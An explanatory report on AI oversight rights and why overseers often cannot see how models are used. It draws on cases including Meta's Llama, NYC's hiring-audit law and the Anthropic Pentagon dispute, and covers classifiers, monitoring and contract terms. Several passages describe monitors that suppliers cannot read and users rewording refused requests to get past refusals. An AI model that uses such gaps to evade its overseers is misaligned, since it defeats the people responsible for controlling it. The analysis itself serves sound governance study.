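# Formal oversight rights over AI systems that the overseer cannot monitor

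## What an oversight right is and what using it requires

An oversight right is a legal or contractual power to set limits on an AI system or its use, to check compliance with them, or to act on a breach. The overseer holds the right, and the overseen party builds or runs the system and must keep within the limits. For example, a company that licenses a language model to customers can forbid certain uses, a statute can let a regulator inspect the firm that trained the model, and an agency can appoint an official to supervise the decisions its software makes.

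Such a right is easier to write down than to use. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organisations outside the European Union, lists what a contract with an AI vendor should contain, including permitted uses, audit rights, incident notification, record retention and remedies for failure. Whether the holder learns of a breach depends on factors outside the text: where the system runs, what it records, who reads the records, and what the holder can do to a party that refuses to comply.

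### The four requirements

An overseer needs four things to use its right: visibility, meaning that it receives information about the system and its use; the skill to interpret that information; the authority to decide that someone broke a limit; and the power to act on that decision.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for human supervision of AI, treating oversight as monitoring plus intervention. Monitoring works only if the relevant cues are available and people notice them and read them correctly. Intervention works only if people have the permission and ability to act, and some action is feasible in the circumstances. The framework mostly concerns people supervising a system at work. For oversight between institutions, it helps to separate authority from power more sharply, because a regulator can be entitled to rule against a company but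 have no way to enforce the ruling.

Meta banned military use of its Llama models but could not monitor how people used them, because it publishes the models for anyone to download. Its terms ruled out "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", with an exception for US authorities and their partners, according to heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised. The evidence came from the researchers' own academic paper, and a military user who published nothing would probably have gone unnoticed. It is unclear how much ChatBIT mattered, because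 the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service and the researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's power to act was also limited, since it could not take back copies that people had already downloaded.

New York City's regulator had documents on automated hiring tools but misread them. Local Law 144 requires employers that use these tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and post a summary online, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of that enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had neither used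 its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. If all 17 were real breaches, the department's detection probability, the chance that a check finds an existing breach, was about 6 percent. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the detection probability would still be low unless the comptroller's count was badly wrong.

In early 2026, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lacked the authority to investigate part of the misuse of Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI. Users had been creating sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and sharing them on the social network X. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, but it could not open one into the separate Grok service, as it explained on 3 February in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material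 with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, searches nothing and cannot produce pornography, and even for chatbots within its scope it leaves much of what they generate unregulated. Ofcom therefore said it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, although it was still demanding answers from xAI and considering a case about age checks. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, cites a Financial Times report of a plan to seek powers that would bring such chatbots clearly within the Act.

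European data protection authorities had the power to fine Clearview AI and issue orders against it, but they could not make it comply. Clearview is a US company that sells facial recognition based on more than 60 billion images collected online. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found it in breach of EU law and fined it roughly €100 million in total. Of that, the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million, and it also issued four orders with penalties for non-compliance, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, accuses it of ignoring the EU decisions. TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* reports noyb's claim that Clearview has no establishment in the EU and has not paid.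 noyb is a party to the dispute, but Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported that Clearview's own chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". Clearview did appeal against a £7.5 million fine in Britain and was still fighting that case in October 2026, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

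More of one requirement rarely makes up for the lack of another. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but doubling the fine would do little while reviewers overlook most violations. One useful exception is that an overseer can use its authority to gain visibility. Ofcom sent legally binding requests for information to X within a week of opening its investigation, and a company that answers such a request inaccurately or late risks a fine.

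### Who oversees whom

The four requirements apply in several kinds of relationship, and the usual weak point differs between them.

A supplier oversees its customers through a contract and a usage policy, which sets out what its model may be used for. If the supplier hosts the model, every request passes through computers it controls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the large providers' documentation, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers a zero-data-retention option, while Google has a standard monitoring tier of 90 days. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the supplier gets no such logs, which is the difficulty with some of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

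A regulator gets its rights over developers from legislation, as the EU's AI Office does over the makers of general-purpose models. The law often assumes more access than anyone outside the company gets. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call this shortfall an "audit gap". They ranked access on a five-step scale, from observing a model's behaviour up to access embedded in the state, and compared the level each legal instrument assumes with the level independent evaluators can routinely obtain. In each of their seven main cases, the available access was too limited for at least one claim the instrument covered. A developer can therefore satisfy a statute with its own paperwork while nobody else can check the underlying claim. The ranking involves judgement, and it bases what evaluators can get on the voluntary access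 agreements of 2024 and 2025, so newer arrangements may have narrowed the gap.

Human review of automated decisions is odd because the overseer usually works for the party being overseen. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a hospital might meet the requirement by having a radiologist check each report that an AI tool drafts. The radiologist can correct individual reports, but noticing that the tool has grown less accurate over several months takes aggregate data. Gaube and colleagues assign that monitoring to a separate layer of oversight with its own staff. In the perspective piece *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that review stays nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, but they do not measure how often this happens.

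Between states, the right would come from an agreement that neither side can count on a higher authority to enforce. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounting for nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. As for technical alternatives, Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the system itself.

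### Why an overseer cannot see

Visibility fails for three reasons, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Sometimes secrecy rules, privacy rules or contracts keep an overseer from information that exists and could otherwise reach it. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers have terms restricting benchmarking, the systematic testing of a model by outsiders. Cohere's terms ban it. The other five have broader clauses against competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, with benchmarking reportedly among its concerns. An outside tester in this position has technical access and lacks only permission, so the remedy is legal or institutional: an exemption for auditors, inspectors with security clearance, or a way to check the content without revealing it.

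In other cases the technology sends the overseer nothing. Llama running on a laboratory's own computers sends no data to Meta, and giving Meta permission to monitor it would not change that. Someone has to build a reporting channel, preferably before delivery. One candidate is attestation, in which hardware produces a cryptographically signed statement of which software it is running. Ansari judges that the technology largely exists but vendors' product decisions are holding it back, and that regulators could require it for AI models within two or three years. No such change would affect the copies of Llama 2 already in circulation.

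The last reason is a lack of staff and expertise. This overlaps with the skill requirement, but it can also keep information from reaching the overseer at all. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls to New York's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. The remedies are training, written procedures and borrowed specialists. The department has agreed to several such measures, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

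Misdiagnosing the obstacle to oversight wastes money. Extra reviewers at Meta would have had nothing to review, and a new data feed would have given New York's inspectors more information to misinterpret. An overseer can also face more than one obstacle at once. On an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, a supplier may need both a log and an employee with the security clearance to enter the building and read it.

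### An invented example

A supplier licenses its model to a government agency under a contract that forbids one use. The agency runs the model on its own servers and makes 1,000,000 requests a month. If the agency is breaking the contract, 100 of those requests, or one in 10,000, are prohibited; otherwise none are. The supplier receives no data from those servers, so it cannot tell the two situations apart.

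Even if the agency gave the supplier a record of every request, reading a month's traffic at one minute per request would take almost 16,700 hours, or about a hundred people working full time. The readers would also have to recognise prohibited requests. If the contract forbids surveillance, an instruction to summarise what is known about a list of people might be a breach or routine personnel work, and the text alone may not show which. The contract could let the supplier, a court or, in effect, the agency decide whether there was a breach. If the supplier won the dispute and ended the licence, the agency would lose its legal right to the model but still have the model's files.

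### Monitoring, verification and audit

Contracts and laws often use these three words loosely, and a drafter who asks for one may need another.

Monitoring is ongoing observation of a system in use. In the example, the supplier would be monitoring the system if a program on the agency's servers recorded every request and forwarded the suspicious ones to the supplier. The program would cover the whole month, but its value would depend on the agency not interfering with it.

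Verification addresses that weakness by checking a specific claim of compliance, such as "we made no prohibited requests in March", against evidence the overseen party cannot easily fake. The agency's own log would not be enough, because somebody could delete lines from it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which concerns agreements between parties that distrust each other, requires the verifier to check that the other side could not have tampered with the evidence as it was created, and that the claims are consistent and accurate.

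Self-reporting falls well short of that standard. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. The city's technology office answered criticism from the state comptroller by pointing to the record number of tools in its latest annual report. A longer list is welcome, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

An audit is a structured examination, at a given time, of a system or organisation against stated criteria. Auditors might spend a week at the agency in April going through staff instructions, access controls and a sample of the records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish internal audits, whose results rarely reach outsiders, from external audits by independent examiners. Audits can cover matters that no request log contains, such as whether staff know the rule. But auditors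 can only learn what happened between visits from records, and Verma and colleagues count poor logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI. If the agency keeps no log of its requests, auditors who arrive in April cannot reconstruct what happened in March, however broad their rights under the audit clause, so the duty to retain records has to start with the first request.

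## Finding out what the overseer can see: AI on classified military networks

Before an overseer asks for logs or an audit, it should work out which records the system already produces and who has them. It can do this on paper, ideally before signing the contract, by asking four questions about each limit:

1. What exactly is the limit? Use the wording that binds the user, which may be narrower than the company's public statement of principles.
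2. What event would break it? Describe the event concretely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
3. What trace would that event leave? It might be a stored request, a score from a classifier (here, a program that rates requests for signs of a forbidden use), a purchase order, or something an employee saw.
4. Who holds the trace, and can the overseer get it without help from the party it oversees?

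In the invented example, any one of the 100 prohibited requests would break the limit. The evidence would be the text of that request on the agency's servers, if the agency keeps logs, and only the agency can read it. The supplier's probability of detecting a violation from its own data is therefore zero, even after a year.

Real limits are often harder to map. A breach may consist of a pattern across thousands of requests, each harmless on its own, or the evidence may lie outside the AI system. Both problems arise with the language models that the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's secondary name since September 2025) uses on classified networks. Enough information is public about three of its suppliers to try the procedure, though the evidence is uneven. Anthropic described its position in court filings, OpenAI published extracts from its contract, and Google's terms come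 from press reports.

### How Anthropic's limits came into dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude through the software company Palantir in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In March 2025 the defence department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, also through partner companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy dropped some of the restrictions on civilian use but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

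The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the sequence of events. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept one. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers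 that might sabotage government systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why the company would not accept lawfulness as the only limit on use. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The company's surveillance limit therefore mattered specifically for legal surveillance, which an "any lawful use" clause would have allowed. Amodei's main objection on weapons was that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

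Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in September, and its request for a rehearing there was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department's use of Claude has meanwhile shrunk. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses. The court papers describe the arrangement in force before and during the dispute.

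### What Anthropic could see

The lawsuits brought out technical details that a supplier would normally keep private, because the government accused Anthropic of having too much control and Anthropic defended itself by showing how little access it had. In March, the government told the California court it was worried about Anthropic's "continued access" to its warfighting infrastructure, according to Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*.

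Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the company's access in a declaration filed on 20 March. According to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, a copy of a WIRED report, he said Anthropic had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Its staff could not log in to a department system to change or disable a model, and they could not see what military users typed. Anthropic could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved. AIChief adds that Ramasamy described an air-gapped system managed by a third-party contractor.

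Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case on 22 April, states that once Claude is running on classified systems, the company has "no visibility" into what the department does with the model and cannot switch it off, change it or steer its behaviour. The company also "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". It can influence the model only before the department deploys it.

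Anthropic had an obvious motive to play down its control, since every power it disclaimed weakened the sabotage charge. But the government runs the systems and had just as strong a motive to show that Anthropic was understating its control, yet it conceded the point. An outsider can rarely get better evidence about a classified system. On 17 March Michael warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note on the appeal, likewise records that the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

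The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical way to enforce. This lack of technical control helped Anthropic against the sabotage charge but weakened its usage policy.

Training was the exception, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will go on refusing them on an air-gapped network, with nobody from the supplier watching. The D.C. Circuit gave this considerable weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noting that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusal has clear weaknesses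 as a means of oversight. On a classified network, Anthropic would not learn that Claude had refused a request, or that the user had then reworded it and got an answer. The department also tests each model before approving it, so it can reject one that refuses too much.

### Mapping the two limits

For the surveillance limit, the hard part is describing what a breach would look like. Amodei worried about the assembly of data that is "individually innocuous", so a breach may be spread over many requests, such as finding a person's address, matching two lists or summarising location records. No single request would give a reader reason to object. To recognise the breach, a reader would have to group the requests by user or project and know where the data came from. The word "mass" also needs a threshold, and "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. The evidence is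 in the prompts, the outputs and the files that users give the model, all on systems that Anthropic cannot enter.

The weapons limit is different because a breach depends on whether a person made a decision between the model's output and the attack, which a request log does not record. A prompt that asks Claude to classify an object in an image could come from an analyst writing a report or from software that will fire a weapon based on the answer. The difference would show in the weapon's design, its test documents and the record of who approved a strike, which the department and its weapons contractors hold. Even with a copy of every prompt, Anthropic might therefore be unable to tell whether the department had kept to this limit.

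Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. How much weight to give this reassurance depends on what the company could see. Complaints about refusals would have given it some evidence, but a customer that ignored the policy would have had no reason to complain.

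### Claude Gov's classifiers and engineers

Another account suggests that Anthropic was much better informed. Within days of the February announcements, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew on public and private sources to report in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov came with a customised safety stack. He wrote that it included trained refusals and external classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later analysis. He also reported that Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries.

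Much of this fits the court record if we distinguish whether a safeguard exists from who can see its output. In a later declaration, which the California court drew on for its undisputed facts, Ramasamy described a "limited monitoring safeguard" on Claude Gov that gives each prompt a risk score. A monitor was therefore running, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the party it was supposed to oversee controlled the system that recorded them.

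Anthropic told the Washington court that any of its cleared engineers who worked on a deployed model would get their access only from the department and would do the department's work under its supervision. An engineer fixing a fault could well see prompts even if the company received none. Anthropic's wording allows for this, because it claims "no visibility" in the introduction to its brief but only no "direct visibility" in the more detailed passage. The public record does not show whether an engineer who saw a likely breach could have told anyone at Anthropic, though secrecy rules would at least have restricted what the engineer could pass on.

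The two accounts conflict over blocking. According to thezvi, the classifiers could refuse requests, but the court recorded that the safeguard on Claude Gov could neither intervene nor affect the model's behaviour. The arrangement may have changed over time or differed between platforms, or somebody may have confused Claude Gov with commercial Claude, whose safeguards can intervene in some cases. The court's version is safer to rely on because it comes from a named executive's formal declaration and the government did not dispute it.

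Mowshowitz also did not know whether the contract guaranteed the engineers' monitoring or the department merely allowed it. For someone drafting a contract, this matters more than the dispute over blocking. If the customer merely allows monitoring, it can end it at any time, and the supplier probably has no claim for breach.

Two proposals from the failed negotiations would have changed what each side learned. Michael wanted a clause saying the department would "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", followed by "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the department avoid the obligation. Even without them, the clause would have left the department to monitor itself, and Anthropic would have received no information unless another clause required a report.

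The other proposal, according to Michael, came at a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would have given Anthropic its own record of the request, though only a user who meant to respect the limit would have called. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's supposed demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and he later gave this meeting as the basis for that charge.

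### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the announcements against Anthropic. It published extracts the next day and added language on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

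The contract wording is narrower than the red lines. It begins by allowing use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols, and then sets these limits:

- On weapons, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.
- On decisions, it will not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require human approval.
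- On surveillance, the February text bars "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders. The March addition says that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".
- On policing, it bars domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military involvement in policing, and other laws permit.

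The March language explicitly covers personal data bought on the commercial market, which closes the gap Amodei had complained about. OpenAI reports that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. It also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so relaxing those rules later would not loosen the contract's limits.

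Some of the contract's wording makes a breach hard to identify. If department policy does not require human control over a certain weapon, letting the model direct it does not breach the contract, although it crosses OpenAI's red line. The word "intentionally" makes a breach depend on what the department meant to do. If a search collects information on thousands of Americans, the department can say it was looking for foreigners, and the evidence of its intent is more in orders and internal messages than in prompts.

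OpenAI puts more trust in the technical arrangements. It describes a cloud-only deployment, with no models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone's own computer). OpenAI runs the safety stack and keeps "full discretion" over it. Engineers with security clearances will work with the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI claims these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, including by running and updating classifiers.

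If OpenAI's staff can read what those classifiers produce, the company has the visibility that Anthropic lacked. Cloud deployment alone does not give a supplier that visibility, since Claude Gov also ran with a commercial cloud provider and Anthropic saw neither prompts nor scores. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say whether flagged requests reach its cleared staff, whether those staff may tell managers without clearance, or whether the department can switch the classifiers off. The quoted contract language covers only permitted and forbidden uses, so OpenAI's own description is the only source for the cloud restriction, the cleared staff and the control of the safety stack.

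"Verify" is also too strong a word for running classifiers on live traffic, which is monitoring. To verify compliance, OpenAI would also need evidence that every request had passed through the classifiers and that nobody had altered the results. It may have such evidence, but it has not described any.

For weapons, OpenAI relies mainly on where the model runs. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the deployment rules out. This argument is reasonable for a drone that may lose its radio link, but less convincing for a system with a dependable connection to a data centre. Refusing to deliver on-device models still has a major advantage as a limit, because OpenAI would know if it had delivered one.

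Full discretion over the safety stack is in some tension with permission for all lawful purposes, for example when a classifier blocks a lawful request that OpenAI considers dangerous. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the lawful-use wording because they believed it would make it illegal to build a safety stack that deliberately refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. He added that this belief might be wrong. OpenAI's position depends on the clause that gives it discretion, but it has not published that clause. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms.

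### Google's reported terms

Google's agreement became public on 28 April 2026 through the technology publication The Information. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out that the report relied on one anonymous source and that Google had not confirmed the terms. Part of it has since gained support. An official in Michael's office confirmed the "lawful use" language to the newspaper behind the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), and a source told Axios the same. Two other reported terms have no comparable confirmation:

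- Google does not have "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", in the wording that the Washington Examiner gives.
- Google must adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which takes this from The Information, contrasts it with OpenAI's "full discretion".

The veto clause attracted much of the criticism, but Anthropic had offered a similar one. On 4 March it proposed to disclaim "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making", AI News reports. Anthropic wanted two firm prohibitions alongside that sentence, which Google's contract, as reported, lacks. A Google spokesperson said the company remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human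 oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the contract's language is aspirational and imposes no legal restrictions. If Turner is right, the procedure stops at its opening question for surveillance and weapons, because the only binding limit is the law.

A clause that denies a supplier a veto over operations need not limit what the supplier can see. The supplier could still have a right to receive a monthly count of flagged requests, for example. None of the reports mentions such a right for Google, but a drafter who fails to secure a veto should still ask for that information.

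What Google can see depends on where the model runs. The spokesperson described the arrangement as API access to commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". With API access, the customer's software sends requests to a model, and if Google runs the servers, those requests at least pass through machines it controls. But "including" suggests that some work happens elsewhere, and the spokesperson did not distinguish classified from unclassified use. It is also unclear whether the 90-day monitoring tier that Ansari found in Google's standard documentation applies here. More than 600 employees had urged the company to refuse all classified work, warning that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

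Google's duty to adjust safety settings should give it one useful record. From each request to relax a filter, Google can learn which filter was causing a problem, and perhaps why. It can keep a dated list of these requests without seeing any prompts. But a relaxed filter will catch less, so the list may be the last information Google gets about what that filter was blocking.

A supplier's bargaining position also affects how much visibility it can get. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May the department had agreed to classified use of AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies. With that many alternatives, the department is less likely to give in to a supplier's threat to withdraw, and a supplier that asks for more visibility than its rivals may lose the contract.

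### When an integrator stands in between

Often another company stood between Anthropic and the soldier or analyst using Claude. Anthropic only provided the model to the department or to a main defence contractor, and the department's platform partners agreed to the usage policy. The court papers name Palantir as the partner for the period from November 2024. Anthropic also won a direct agreement with the department in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Neither contract is public, so an outsider cannot tell which limits applied to which users, or whether Palantir had to include Anthropic's restrictions in its own contract with the department.

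An integrator changes the answers to the procedure's questions. The party that breaks the limit may have no contract with the supplier, which would then have to pursue the integrator for something the integrator's customer did. The integrator's platform may record which user ran which application on which data, and these traces could reveal a surveillance project far better than isolated prompts. The platform may also generate the prompts itself, in which case they reveal little about what the user wanted. The integrator might therefore be the best-informed party in the chain, but it earns its money from the department and has little reason to volunteer bad news about its customer.

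The supplier can always ask, but one such question turned out badly for Anthropic. Michael's memorandum complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to one of the department's software vendors. The record does not show how the executive had heard of the use, or whether the worry was about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. Even so, the D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas operation as one reason for upholding the exclusion, because the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California judge, by contrast, held that asking probing questions does not make a supplier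 a potential adversary. A supplier that wants to ask such questions should have the contract state that it may, whom it may ask, and that asking is not a ground for termination.

The table applies the procedure to each supplier, with "not public" marking the gaps in the record.

| Supplier and limit | Trace of a breach | Holder of the trace | Supplier's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | A pattern across prompts, outputs and data files; risk scores for prompts | The department, and possibly its integrator and cloud provider. Anthropic sees neither prompts nor scores. Not public: what the integrator records | Can withdraw or withhold new models; cannot disable a deployed one. Not public: its rights against the integrator |
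| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Weapon design, test documents and strike approvals; prompts alone may not show it | The department and its weapons contractors | As above |
| OpenAI: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | Prompts and classifier flags; orders and messages that show intent | The department for evidence of intent. Not public: whether OpenAI's staff see prompts or flags | Says it can update its classifiers and terminate. Not public: whether it may block lawful requests |
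| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | A model on an edge device; for connected weapons, system design and approval records | OpenAI for edge deliveries; the department for the rest | Can refuse to supply edge models; can terminate |
| OpenAI: no high-stakes decisions that require human approval | Records of who approved each decision | The department | Can terminate. Not public: any right to see the approval records |
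| Google (as reported): lawful use only; its position on surveillance and weapons may not be binding | Prompts; requests to relax safety settings | Google for the settings requests. Not public: who can read classified prompts | No veto over lawful operations; must adjust settings on request. Not public: its termination rights |

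## Judging a finding of "no evidence of misuse": Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense

When a supplier investigates a customer and finds no misuse, either the customer kept to the rules or the investigators missed something. Microsoft published such a finding about Israel's Ministry of Defense in May 2025, and four months later it cut off some of the ministry's services after a newspaper reported mass surveillance. The data in question was on Microsoft's own cloud platform, Azure, which gave Microsoft an advantage that Anthropic lacked on the Pentagon's classified networks.

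### The finding of May 2025

Microsoft's oversight right came from its standard terms for all customers, which require human oversight and access controls for AI and forbid uses that harm people. The company later stressed that the terms also forbid helping mass surveillance of civilians. After employees and press reports raised concerns that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI to target people in Gaza, the company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts.

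Microsoft (2025) published the result on 15 May. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence "to date" that anyone had used the technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for the Associated Press that, in the same unsigned post, the company acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

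Microsoft also said it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers and devices, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* reports that No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, thought this admission contradicted the finding. The criticism is slightly unfair, because a company can report on what it examined and admit that it examined nothing else. But a reader of the post would have assumed that the reviewers had covered Azure, and Microsoft did not mention whether anyone had looked at what the ministry stored there.

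### What the journalists reported

On 6 August The Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. They had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to a segregated area of Azure. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units buy Microsoft's cloud services. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings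 to plan airstrikes.

None of this storage was in the places Microsoft had said it could not see. A Microsoft spokesperson told the journalists that the company had never known about the surveillance and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own accounts.

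Some employees may have known more than headquarters did. One leaked document described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit. An intelligence source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of server space and that the files were audio. The source said it was "pretty clear" what the files were.

That may also explain why Microsoft found no evidence of misuse in May. The finding rested on assurances from Israel-based staff, which senior executives in the United States had begun to doubt, according to a Guardian report relayed in Arab News' *Unit 8200 uses Azure cloud service to store millions of phone calls*. *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported a concern that some employees had concealed information when the first reviewers questioned them.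 These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they fit later events. The head of Microsoft Israel and several governance managers left in 2026, after headquarters had investigated whether the subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

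### What the second review examined

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, reported the first results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records (financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages) but had not opened anything the ministry stored on Azure.

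Microsoft found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Records like these can show how much storage a customer used, where, and which services it paid for, but not whether the files were phone calls or whose calls they were. Microsoft depended on the newspaper for that information. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

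Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Other suppliers could also ask the customer for an explanation, because the customer can read the files. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

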